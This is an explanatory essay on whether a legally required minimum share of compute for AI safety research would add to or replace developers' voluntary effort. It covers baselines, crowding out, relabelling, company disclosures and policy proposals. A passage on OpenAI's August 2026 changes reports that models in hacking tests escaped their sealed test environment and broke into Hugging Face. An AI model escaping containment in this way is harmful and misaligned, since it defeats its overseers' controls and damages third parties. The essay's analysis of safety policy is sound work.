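# Whether required AI safety research adds to voluntary effort or replaces it

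## How to tell whether a required safety share adds anything

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI systems. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, the research group Epoch AI estimates the AI chip use of five of them: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Frontier developers do some safety research, but no US law sets how much. Several proposals would set a minimum. One of them, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, suggests 25 percent of a company's computing power as a possible figure. Whether such a rule would produce more safety research depends on what the developers would have done without it.

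Computing power is the amount of work a developer's specialised chips can do in a given time, and AI research uses a lot of it. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, divides its use into three categories. Serving customers means running finished models for paying users. Capability research means building more able models and finding better ways to build them. Safety research aims to lower the chance that the models do harm. All three use the same chips, so chip time used for safety research is not available for customers or capability research.

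A safety share is safety research as a percentage of a stated total, and a safety floor is a safety share that developers must reach. The share depends on which total is used. Gan's reference case assumes that 50 percent of all computing power goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers, so the safety share is 5 percent of all computing power or about 9 percent of research computing power. Anthropic estimated that its own safety work used about 6 percent of its research computing power during one week in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

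### Why developers do too little, and why they do any

A developer that publishes a good method for detecting when a model lies pays for the chips and salaries itself, but every rival can use the method. Economists call such a method a public good, which *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* defines as something available to all that one person can use without leaving less for others. According to Alonso-Borrego, Forcadell and colleagues (2012) in *Assessing the Effect of Public Subsidies on Firm R&D Investment*, a main reason for subsidising company research is that a firm that cannot keep the full return on its discoveries will invest too little in making them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies the point to frontier AI, particularly exploratory safety research, where the costs come early and much of the benefit goes to others.

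Much of the harm also falls on people other than the developer and its customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of intimate images made with AI without the subject's consent. The victims suffer psychological and social harm that never appears in the developer's accounts.

Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn built an economic model of firms racing to be first to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs at or beyond human level across a wide range of mental tasks. In their model, as more firms enter, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed and a smaller share into safety, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Every firm may prefer a slower, safer race but be unable to slow down alone.

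These arguments cannot establish how big the resulting shortfall is. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) acknowledged that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, and based its concern on economic principles and evidence from other fields.

Some safety research pays for itself, however, because a chatbot that insults people or invents legal advice is hard to sell. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers travel agencies that buy a chatbot from a model provider. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad advice about cancelling a booking, this damages the agency's reputation but not the provider's. The provider still gains from making the model safer, because the agencies will pay a higher fee for it. But the agencies keep part of the gain through bargaining, so the provider may invest less in safety than would maximise profit across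 the industry. Tsoy's analysis covers everyday errors but not catastrophes, which customers will presumably pay less to prevent because none of them has experienced one.

Reputation is a longer-term incentive. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that a company expecting to deal with the same customers and regulators for years should see responsible development as in its own interest. Staff also push companies toward responsible development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that employees, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. Signing takes little effort, but a company that competes for these people has a reason to fund safety work they care about.

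Some developers say they are committed to developing AI responsibly. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes the company's charter as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) finds similar declarations at other companies, but notes that these are private firms with an incentive to beat their competitors.

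The effect of a legal minimum depends on why a developer does safety research. Work that makes a product saleable will continue whatever the law requires. Work done for reputation is more likely to be cut, because a developer can point to its compliance with the law, and the public may give it little extra credit for 15 percent over 10. A developer acting from conviction might do less if it wants the industry as a whole to do enough and the law makes its rivals do more, but if it had held back for fear of losing ground to those rivals, it could now do more itself.

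### Additionality and the baseline

Additionality is the part of an activity that would not have happened without a policy. Measuring it requires comparing the same period with and without the policy, but only one of those versions ever takes place. Frontier Economics' *Counterfactuals for Research and Innovation Evaluation* (2024), a review for the United Kingdom's public research funder, treats this comparison as essential to judging any research policy. Pannell Discussions' *Additionality* (2014), a post on an economist's blog, calls it the "with versus without" principle. As an example of officials overlooking it, the post cites the US Department of Agriculture, which spent many millions of dollars promoting conservation practices that farmers would have adopted anyway.

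The baseline for a safety floor is what a developer would have spent on safety research without the requirement. Nobody can observe this baseline once the rule applies, so it has to be estimated. Last year's figure, which Haykel proposes to use for a US tax credit in *AI Security Tax Incentives*, can be badly misleading in an industry growing this fast. In Gan's scenario, installed computing power doubles every six months, so a developer that kept its safety share at 5 percent would be doing twice as much safety research after six months even without a rule. An official who compared the amounts before and after would wrongly attribute the whole increase to the floor.

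Crowding out occurs when a subsidy or requirement causes voluntary spending to fall. It is full when the fall cancels the whole gain and partial when it cancels some. Crowding in occurs when the policy causes voluntary spending to rise. Alonso-Borrego and colleagues describe both effects for research subsidies, where public money may add to a firm's own spending or replace it.

With a floor, the most worrying form of crowding out is the ceiling effect, in which developers who would otherwise have stayed above the floor fall towards it. Theory does not settle whether this would happen. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) analyses a case in which one firm builds a general-purpose AI system and another adapts it to a particular use. In this model, a legal minimum on the adapting firm can reduce the final level of safety if it is set below the level the two firms would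 have reached without regulation. The builder knows that the law will hold the other firm to the minimum, so it can leave more of the safety work to that firm. This cannot happen if the minimum is at or above the unregulated level.

In Tsoy's model of a similar supply chain, minimum safety levels raise investment rather than backfire. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's stylised costs and its failure to represent competition and bargaining directly, so the result depends on modelling choices. Both models concern a supplier and its customers, whereas rivals with separate safety programmes face a different decision. The lesson that a single floor will be a weak rule for developers already above it still applies when rivals' safety shares differ widely.

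Relabelling means counting existing or unrelated work as safety research to meet the floor. Developers have plenty of room to do this, because the AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities. For example, Tsoy counts reinforcement learning from human feedback as safety investment. This method uses people's judgments of a model's answers to train the model, which also makes chatbots more useful. A developer whose safety share is 2 percent has a strong reason to classify such work as safety research if it must meet a 10 percent floor.

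Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would rule out such claims by classing all work with any positive effect on capabilities as capability work, including mixed projects. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, seek a definition that still works when companies reframe what they do, and accept that the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect definition. They want to slow capability research, so they would rather count too much as capability work than too little. A safety floor that drew the same strict line would exclude some useful safety research merely because it also improves the model.

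### The accounting, with an example

These pieces fit together in one identity:

> Real change in safety research = increases by developers below the floor − relabelled work − cuts by developers above the floor + crowding in

Each term is a difference from the developer's own baseline for the same period. The increases are those that developers report, so relabelled work must be subtracted. Crowding in is any voluntary effort that the rule prompts beyond the required increases. The race model gives one reason to expect it. If one company can convincingly commit to more safety, its competitors should respond by slowing down too, and a minimum that binds every company is one way to make such commitments convincing.

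In an invented example, developers A, B and C are equal in size and would keep their safety shares at 2, 6 and 15 percent without a rule, for an average of 7.7 percent. A law then sets a floor of 10 percent, so A adds 8 points and B adds 4. If C stays at 15 percent, the average rises to 11.7 percent. If C drops to the floor, its 5-point cut offsets part of the 12 points that A and B added, and the average rises only to 10 percent.

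Suppose also that a quarter of the increase at A and B is relabelled work, which removes another 3 points. That leaves 12 − 3 − 5 = 4 points across three developers, an average real gain of 1.3 points, compared with 2.3 in the official figures.

If C is instead four times as large as each of the others, the weighted average before the law is 11.3 percent, because C has the highest safety share and most of the industry's computing power. If C then drops to the floor, the average falls to 10 percent. Everyone complies, and A has multiplied its safety share by five, but the industry does less safety research than it would have without the law.

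| Invented case | A | B | C | Average, equal sizes | Average, C four times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 2 | 6 | 15 | 7.7 | 11.3 |
| Floor of 10, C stays | 10 | 10 | 15 | 11.7 | 13.3 |
| Floor of 10, C drops | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| C drops, and a quarter of the increase at A and B is relabelled | 8 | 9 | 10 | 9.0 | 9.5 |

*Real safety shares, in percent.*

If C is four times the size of each of the others, a drop from 15 to 12 percent, still above the floor, cancels everything that A and B add, even if all of their work is genuine. If C drops to the floor, its loss cancels their gain when C is 2.4 times as large as each of them, or only 1.8 times with the relabelling. What the largest developer does above the floor can therefore matter more than what all the developers below it do.

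The identity counts only safety research, but developers can also change their other activities. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), raising every lab's safety share to 25 percent leads racing labs to increase capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their computing power, leaving none for customers. Risk still falls, but the labs offset part of the extra safety by racing faster. A real increase in safety research may therefore reduce risk by less than its size suggests.

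### Why compliance proves little

A regulator can check compliance with one number from each developer, but every developer could comply without adding any safety research. Suppose the floor is 10 percent of research computing power and a developer starts from Gan's reference split, with 5 percent of all computing power on safety research and 50 percent on capability research. The developer then moves 5 percentage points from capability research to serving customers. Safety research now gets 5 of the 50 points spent on research, which meets the floor, although the developer has added no computing time to it. Some people would welcome the cut in capability research, but that is a different result from the one the rule is written to produce.

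Bunching, an unusual concentration of firms at or just above a threshold, is more informative but not conclusive. If most developers report 10 or 11 percent under a 10 percent floor, the rule has almost certainly changed what they do or what they report, but the bunching does not show whether they moved up or down. A and B rose to the floor, while C fell to it. If C had started at 25 percent instead of 15, and the three were equal in size, the average would have fallen from 11 to 10 percent, and the reports after the law would look the same.

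With data on thousands of firms, a statistician can check whether fewer than expected fall just below the required share, which suggests that some raised their share or relabelled enough work to appear to. If fewer than expected are above it, that suggests some cut back. Five developers are too few for this method, and a rule that covers all of them leaves no similar company outside the rule for comparison.

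The best substitute is each developer's own record from before anyone expected the rule, measured with the same definition of safety research used afterwards. An evaluator could then see that C's share was once 15 percent. But without the rule, C might have cut its share to 10 percent or raised it to 20, and the size of the ceiling effect depends on which it would have done.

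## What developers spend on safety when nothing requires it

Anthropic is the only developer that has published an estimate of the share of its research devoted to safety before any rule required it. The estimate covers one week in July 2026. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI have published no comparable figure. The chip-use estimates described in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) do not separate safety from other research, so outsiders have only a rough total for these four.

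### Anthropic's one-week figure

Anthropic released its estimate on September 17, 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on leading developers a few days earlier to coordinate a slowdown. The company proposed to track how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), and what computing power is used for. It included computing power partly because this is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

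Safety research used about 6 percent of Anthropic's computing power for AI research and development between July 13 and July 20, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). That percentage excludes the chips that serve customers. If research and development took 55 percent of all computing power, as Gan assumes, safety research would have used about 3.3 percent of the total.

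Anthropic defined safety research narrowly, excluding work that improves both safety and capability, as Dean and Larsen also would. It also left out the computing power used to run its safety classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous uses of its models. For both reasons, the company calls the 6 percent figure conservative. A looser definition would raise the figure, but Anthropic has not said how much mixed work it does, so outsiders cannot tell whether the figure would rise to 8 percent or 30 percent.

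The company also argues that measuring by computing power understates its safety effort, because safety research usually needs far less of it than training a frontier model. This is plausible, since a few people can spend months working out why a small model gives deceptive answers and use very few chips, while one large training run can occupy an enormous number of chips for weeks. But the argument is also convenient for any developer that devotes a low share of its computing power to safety, and testing it would require figures for safety staff and budgets.

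News outlets disagree about what another number in the same disclosure, 12 percent, measures. IT之家 reports it as safety's share of the computing power used for AI-driven research, while EconoTimes reports it as AI-driven work's share of all research computing power. If IT之家 is right, Anthropic's safety research relies on AI agents more than its other research does, which further complicates the baseline. On that reading, if AI-driven work used a quarter of the research computing power in July, safety's share of the other three quarters would have been 4 percent. If AI-driven work then grew to half of the total and safety's share of each part stayed the same, the overall safety share would rise from 6 to 8 percent without anyone at the company deciding to favour safety.

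Such a shift could happen quickly. IT之家 reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. A July figure may be a poor guide to what Anthropic would do in December, let alone in the first year of a new law.

A single week is also a small sample, since the safety share would look low during a big training run and high between runs. Anthropic calls its measurements prototypes and accepts that comparing developers would require common methods and independent checks. It plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to its internal data so they can monitor these figures, and it expects the figures to change if developers coordinate a slowdown.

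Still, Anthropic had little reason to adjust its spending to affect this figure, because the figure covers a week two months before Anthropic published the result and no legal requirement depended on it. That may be less true of future disclosures. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic discussed uses for such measurements, including reserving computing power for safety work. Once developers expect such a reserve to become compulsory, what they report may depend partly on what they hope the rule will say.

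### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

The best-known figure for voluntary safety spending comes from a promise by OpenAI and is much higher than 6 percent. In July 2023 the company announced a team for "superalignment", its word for getting AI systems that are far more capable than people to do what people intend. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who had led the company's alignment team, were to run it. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had "secured to date", for use over four years, according to Fortune (2024).

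The words "secured to date" fix the amount at a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had obtained by July 2023, while its total went on growing. Many people took the promise to mean a fifth of everything OpenAI had, and the South China Morning Post reported that the mission would use a fifth of the company's computing power. OpenAI could have kept its promise and still had a very small safety share by 2027. If its total doubled every year, the allotment would fall from 20 percent of the total to 10 percent after one year, 5 percent after two and 1.25 percent after four. If the total doubled every six months, as in Gan's scenario, the allotment would be below 0.1 percent after four years. "Secured" may have covered chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, which would make the allotment larger, but it would still shrink as a share.

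The team apparently did not receive even the smaller amount of computing power, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work who spoke to Fortune. No public record shows how much it did receive. In May 2024, less than a year after the announcement, Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI, and the company disbanded the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups.

The programme was also less new than it looked. OpenAI presented it as an addition to its existing work on making current models such as ChatGPT safer. But *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (AIwire, 2023) reports Leike as saying that most of the previous alignment team had joined the new one. Adding the new team's budget to the old alignment team's would therefore count many of the same people twice.

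A floor can displace only spending that would have happened without it, so the baseline should be that spending rather than what a developer has announced. Suppose that lawmakers in 2023 had considered a floor of 10 percent of all computing power, and that OpenAI's true safety share was 3 percent. An official who took OpenAI's 20 percent pledge at face value would have used it as the baseline and warned that the floor might lead the company to cut its share by 10 points. The floor would actually have required an increase of 7 points. The same mistake can make a voluntary system look better than it is, since a company that has pledged 20 percent seems to need no rule.

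The episode also bears on why developers do safety research. OpenAI got credit for the pledge on the day it made it, but the computing power would have come out of other teams' allocations over four years, where outsiders could not see it. Under these conditions, safety work that a company does for its reputation is easily neglected, even when the company has no legal requirement to use as an excuse. At least the people who ran the team evidently believed in the work too, but they did not control the allocation of computing power.

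Other commitments have changed as well. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of AI companies, describes Anthropic's responsible scaling policy as a pledge to stop building systems if their capabilities exceeded the company's ability to keep them safe. Anthropic later loosened the policy to compete with its peers. The policy set conditions for continuing and did not promise an amount of research, so the change is weak evidence about Anthropic's safety share. But it shows that competition can weaken a commitment at a company that treats safety as central to its mission.

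A developer can also meet a voluntary safety goal early. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for such discoveries. Anthropic set a deadline of January 1, 2027 and said it had only moderate confidence of succeeding. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company's archive of goals it has completed or substantially changed, records that it finished on October 6, 2026. Anthropic can change these goals itself. This one specified a result rather than an amount of staff or chips, and the method relies on automation, so the company may have used more of either than it had planned, or less.

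### Safeguards after an incident

In August 2026 OpenAI produced another figure of 20 percent, almost unrelated to the earlier one. The company had begun to monitor its riskiest internal work more closely, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, reported that this adds about 20 percent to the computing power that work uses. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, specifies that the percentage is relative to the monitored inference, meaning the computing power used to run models rather than update them. The overhead varies considerably from one training or evaluation job to another.

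The share of OpenAI's total computing power that goes to monitoring depends on how much work it monitors. If a developer uses 100 units in total and monitors 25 units of inference, monitoring adds 5 units, or a little under 5 percent of the new total. In this example, reading the August figure to mean that 20 percent of all computing power goes to safety would overstate the share about fourfold.

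Monitoring is also an operational safeguard that protects against the models a developer is running now, whereas safety research produces knowledge that may protect against later models, including those of other companies. OpenAI's August 18 statement on its changes, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, puts alignment research and monitoring under separate headings. Anthropic made a similar separation when it left its classifiers out of the 6 percent.

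The separation matters to a floor because developers would voluntarily do different amounts of monitoring and research. A developer has strong reasons of its own to stop its agents from breaking into other companies' computers. It is likely to underfund research that any rival can use, and a floor that counts monitoring may add little to that research. Monitoring also grows with the activity it covers. A developer that did 50 percent more training would need roughly 50 percent more monitoring, so it could report more safety work merely because it was doing more capability research. Better research could even lower the reported share. If a new method cut the monitoring overhead from 20 to 10 percent with no loss of protection, the developer would be just as safe but would appear to be doing less.

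However, the August changes are good evidence that voluntary effort can rise quickly. In July, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills had escaped their sealed-off test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On August 7, Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, performed so well in internal tests that the company could not rule out a "critical" level of cyber risk under its safety framework. OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company also shifted resources towards safety.

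These steps were expensive, and Constantin notes that OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the monitoring. According to 刘, the company's operating loss had just grown from $9.3 billion in the first quarter to $12.3 billion in the second, and its investors were unhappy that revenue was growing more slowly than Anthropic's. A company concerned only with the next quarter would not have taken these steps at that time. Some online commentators suspected a marketing exercise or a cover for a training run that was going badly, and 刘 concedes that outsiders can hardly tell whether they are right. A bad training run would explain the pause better than the added computing cost, because it gives no reason to spend more on monitoring the other runs.

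OpenAI was also the only developer to respond this way. Anthropic had disclosed three security incidents from its model tests in July, but said it saw no need to slow down. A baseline estimated from one developer's response would not have predicted the other's.

If a safety floor had taken effect on July 1, 2026, an official would have seen OpenAI shift resources towards safety by September and would naturally have credited the law, although the company made the change because of a break-in and a test result. OpenAI could also let the extra effort lapse once the alarm fades, and if a floor came into force at about that time, an official could mistake the decline for a ceiling effect. With five developers and a serious incident every few months, a baseline needs to cover several years, but the public record for safety computing power covers eight days.

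### Staff, money and publications

Computing power is only one measure of effort. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose several others in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, though their purpose is to track how far AI is taking over AI research. These measures include the number of researchers, how researchers divide their time, how computing power is distributed, and the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than labour. They expect that companies could track headcount, computing power and the capital share fairly easily, but that recording researchers' time would take more work. Outsiders could estimate headcount and computing power from public sources. Because some of this information is commercially sensitive, they suggest that governments collect it confidentially and perhaps publish only industry totals.

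Headcount captures small teams that use few chips, but it is becoming a worse measure of effort because a safety researcher who directs a hundred AI agents counts the same as one who directs none. Chan and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether AI raises the productivity of safety teams as much as that of other teams. If it raises the productivity of capability teams more, a constant share of staff working on safety would conceal a fall in safety's share of the work. Measuring spending avoids this problem by adding chips and salaries together, but a few very highly paid researchers can move the total, and a developer has to decide how to price chips that it owns.

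Outsiders can most easily measure a company's safety effort by the share of its publications that are about safety. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026), Finke counted 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index, which begins in 2023. A language model read each title and estimated the probability that the work concerned safety, capabilities or something else. Finke converted each safety probability to a yes or no, then fitted a curve for each company to show how its safety share changed over time.

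The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic. The decline at Anthropic surprised Finke most, and he concluded that the company's reputation for safety came mostly from its work around 2023. But Finke allowed that Anthropic's safety research might have held steady while its product teams published more. The uncertainty ranges for the three companies overlap or nearly do.

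The count gives every item equal weight, whether two people spent a fortnight on it or forty people spent a year. DeepMind also sets a lower bar for adding a paper to its index than OpenAI does for posting on its blog. Readers raised further problems in the comments on Finke's cross-post of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*. The count missed many of Anthropic's safety posts, which appear only on a separate alignment blog. DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its frontier models, which lowers its safety share.

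The most damaging objection is that developers rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable. A company that kept all of its capability research secret and published one safety paper would score 100 percent. Publication shares might still have helped track one company over time if it had stayed equally secretive, but Finke attributes the trend at Anthropic to a change in the company's secrecy. As a baseline, the count shows that these three companies publish some safety research without a safety floor, but not how much effort that research takes.

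A hypothetical developer illustrates how much the baseline depends on the choice of measure. It uses 100 units of research computing power, of which 6 go to safety research, 10 to mixed work and 84 to capability research. Its operational safeguards use another 5 units. It employs 1,000 researchers, 150 of them on safety, and spends $8 billion on research chips and $2 billion on research staff. For simplicity, everyone earns the same.

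| Measure of the invented developer's effort | Safety share, percent | Increase needed to reach a floor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Research computing power, safety research only | 6.0 | 4.0 points |
| Research computing power, mixed work included | 16.0 | None |
| Research computing power plus safeguards | 10.5 | None |
| Research staff | 15.0 | None |
| Research budget | 7.8 | 2.2 points |

The developer does the same work in every row. On the strictest measure of computing power, it is well below a 10 percent floor and would have to do more. If the law counted staff instead, the developer could move 50 of its 150 safety researchers to capability work and still comply. The same floor could therefore increase safety work or allow a ceiling effect, depending on which measure the regulator uses.

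The choice of measure also affects how a developer would respond to a requirement. It can raise safety's share of computing power by running the same experiments on larger models, whether or not it learns more from them. It can raise safety's share of staff by changing job titles. If the requirement is a share of the budget, the developer can use whichever of these methods is cheaper.

By its own narrow definition, Anthropic would have to increase its safety share to meet any floor above 6 percent, so a floor could act as a ceiling for Anthropic only if it were lower or the definition were looser. If the law counted mixed work and safeguards, Anthropic might already exceed a 10 percent floor and be free to cut back. Outsiders can't tell whether the other four developers are above or below either percentage.

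## Proposals for a minimum safety share of computing power

The most detailed proposal for a safety floor comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The group published its plan in August 2026, after about a week's work, in response to the open letter from AI company employees. The safety floor is one of several tools in the plan for "pacing" frontier AI, which means delaying the date at which systems of a given ability exist. The group calls its ideas tentative and gives its percentages as examples, without deriving them from an estimate of how much safety research is needed.

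Under this proposal, each company would have to use a minimum share of its computing power for safety research that it publishes, or donate that share to AI safety nonprofits. The floor would start at about 5 percent and later rise to about 25 percent. Another rule would reserve perhaps 70 percent for outside customers, which would leave only 5 percent for capability research once the safety floor reached 25 percent. Outside auditors with extensive access to the companies would check the figures. The proposal also includes a pilot run by the government and the companies, with a floor of 5 to 20 percent, partly to settle how much the companies must publish.

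The group would prefer to limit the risk that each company may run, as judged by outside assessors. But it concedes that such a limit may give companies too little reason to do research whose benefits come only in the long run. A company could meet a monthly risk limit with better monitoring alone, whereas a minimum safety share would require it to do research.

### Publication in place of a definition

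A regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, because a company knows far more about its own work and most projects mix the two. The AI Futures Project would therefore have auditors check something easier to establish, whether the company has published the work. A company that used its required safety share for capability research would then pay the full cost of work that also benefited its competitors.

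Suppose a developer learns from an experiment how to train its models 10 percent more cheaply. Keeping the method secret would give it an advantage over its rivals, but if it has to publish, they can use the method too and most of the advantage disappears. The developer then has much less reason to pass the experiment off as safety research.

A developer would still have some reason to run an experiment that lowers its training costs, even if it had to publish the results, because the law would make it use the computing power for published work of one kind or another. It may prefer lower training costs to a safety result that its customers never notice. Publication should deter a leading developer more than it deters one that is behind, because the leader has the most to lose by helping its rivals.

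The group allows for this problem in its modelling. It assumes that the 25 percent spent on safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent spent directly on capability research. The plan deliberately leaves 5 percent for capability research, so half of the remaining capability effort would come from safety research. The group also wants the opening floor to be low enough that the outcome would be acceptable even if all of the work effectively went to capabilities. The 5 percent stage is mainly a test of the rules, and that test could succeed without adding any safety research.

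By default, a company would publish all results and code, except for exemptions approved in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. Researchers could ask the auditors for permission to withhold more, but the auditors would make sure the company published any capability progress. The minimum share would rise only once the arrangement was producing safety progress without too much capability progress.

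Requiring publication may make safety research less relevant. A company will hesitate to use its best unreleased algorithms in experiments that it must publish, so its researchers may end up studying older or simpler systems. The requirement also makes it harder to measure how much research a minimum share adds. Suppose a developer uses 4 percent of its computing power for safety research, all of it unpublished. A 5 percent minimum for published research adds 5 percentage points if the unpublished work continues, but only 1 point if the developer replaces it. The official figure would rise from 0 to 5 percent in both cases. In the second case, the developer might also have given up studies of the models it was about to release.

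The AI Futures Project suggests a competitive alternative, a floor for research that may stay inside the company. Auditors would verify that the work was safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by using any capability insights in its frontier models. The regulator would adjust the floor according to those gains. This would let researchers work on the newest systems, but it would again require the judgments that publication was supposed to avoid.

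Donating computing power to nonprofits makes relabelling harder, because outsiders choose the experiments. But a developer could donate instead of doing its own safety research, and a nonprofit that had planned to rent chips could spend the money on something else. In either case, the computing power used for safety research would increase by less than the amount donated. Nonprofits might also lack the staff to use several percent of a frontier developer's computing power well.

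### Other proposed shares

*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, November 2026) calls on developers to commit to using 25 percent of their computing power for safety, or on governments to press them to do so, by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The share would then rise as capabilities grew. GPT-6 Astra scores 169. It was the strongest public model at the time of the hack that the proposal uses as its reference point for AI damage.

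The percentage comes from nuclear power, where safety often takes at least 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital costs, according to ptd. The trigger is based on a comparison between the hack, which caused $3 billion to $6 billion of damage, and Chernobyl, which caused about $700 billion. If the danger doubles with every 5 points on the index, it grows by a factor of about 150 over the 36 points from 169 to 205. Damage from the hack would then scale to between $440 billion and $880 billion, a range that includes Chernobyl's.

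The author admits that the doubling assumption is heavily simplified. The nuclear comparison is also loose, since a reactor's containment building and emergency cooling are more like OpenAI's monitoring than like safety research. ptd considers 25 percent clearly too low for such capable systems, but achievable and useful as a precedent for a more sophisticated pause.

Gan recounts an earlier call for a larger share, made in 2024 by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, who wanted at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Those budgets include salaries as well as chips, and "ethical use" covers more than the safety research discussed here.

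No US law sets a minimum safety share. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, but not to do a set amount of safety research. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for federal legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. None of these is a safety share, although a government could use a safety share for pacing. An August 2026 report by IFP, a US think tank, comes closer. It proposes encouraging companies to shift resources to either safety research or wider use of existing AI once automated AI research passes a risk threshold. But none of the report's 23 recommendations sets a percentage, and a company could respond by shifting resources only to wider use.

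Dean and Larsen propose capping the share of computing power used for capability research instead of setting a minimum for safety research. In their example, a company starts with 4 percent of its computing power in research that barely affects capabilities. When capability research falls from 66 to 20 percent, that share rises to 11 percent, and the share for customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. The cap does not guarantee the increase in safety research, because the company could give customers all the computing power it took from capability research and keep its safety share at 4 percent.

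### What the floors would ask of a developer

These proposals use different totals, and so does the only published baseline, Anthropic's estimate of 6 percent of research computing power. To convert a share of research computing power into a share of all computing power, multiply it by the fraction that goes to research:

> safety share of all computing power = safety share of research computing power × research share of all computing power

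Assuming research takes 70 percent of Anthropic's computing power, safety's share of the total is 0.06 × 0.70, or about 4.2 percent. Gan cites estimates that research took about three quarters of OpenAI's computing budget in 2024 and about half in 2025, and about 60 percent of Anthropic's in 2025. According to Anthropic's accounts, paying customers accounted for no more than 27 percent of its computing spending in the first half of 2026, but the rest includes free users and internal use as well as research. These figures all measure spending, which may not match chip time. Dean and Larsen use similar numbers in their illustration, where 68 percent of computing power goes to research and about 6 percent of that (one seventeenth) goes to work that barely affects capabilities.

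| | Percent of all computing power, if research takes 55 percent | The same, if research takes 70 percent | Percent of research computing power, if research takes 55 percent | The same, if research takes 70 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, one week in July 2026 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 6 | 6 |
| Opening floor | 5 | 5 | 9.1 | 7.1 |
| Later floor | 25 | 25 | 45.5 | 35.7 |
| One third of research | 18.3 | 23.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

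*The last row treats a third of the research budget as a third of research computing power. All rows hold the research share of all computing power fixed.*

With research at 70 percent of all computing power, a 5 percent floor would require a developer like Anthropic to do about a fifth more safety research than it did in that July week. A 25 percent floor would require six times as much. If the developer took all of that increase from capability research, capability research would shrink by almost a third, from about 66 to 45 percent of all computing power. Bengio's third of the research budget would come to about 23 percent of all computing power, slightly less than the 25 percent floor.

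Small changes in the assumptions could determine whether Anthropic already meets the opening floor of 5 percent. Its 6 percent would be enough if research took more than 83 percent of computing power, or if the law counted safeguard classifiers and these used as little as 1 percent of the total. Neither change would close much of the gap to the 25 percent floor. The 5 percent floor might therefore add almost no safety research at Anthropic but a lot at a developer with a safety share of 1 percent, if there is one.

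The opening floor is also unlikely to cause a ceiling effect at Anthropic, which, at 4.2 percent, has no excess to cut. A developer at 12 percent could cut its safety research by more than half and still comply. A 25 percent floor is very unlikely to cause a ceiling effect unless the definition of safety research is loose, but it would be much harder to meet honestly, and developers would gain much more by relabelling other work as safety research.

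### Who gives up the computing power

A minimum safety share leaves open whether capability research or service to customers shrinks to make room for it. Gan studies this choice in a model of one developer moving from AI that can fully automate coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. The move takes 18 months at full speed with the reference split of computing power, which is 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers. In the model, a regulator wants to minimise the chance of losing control of AI but can impose only a limited loss of service on customers and a limited delay.

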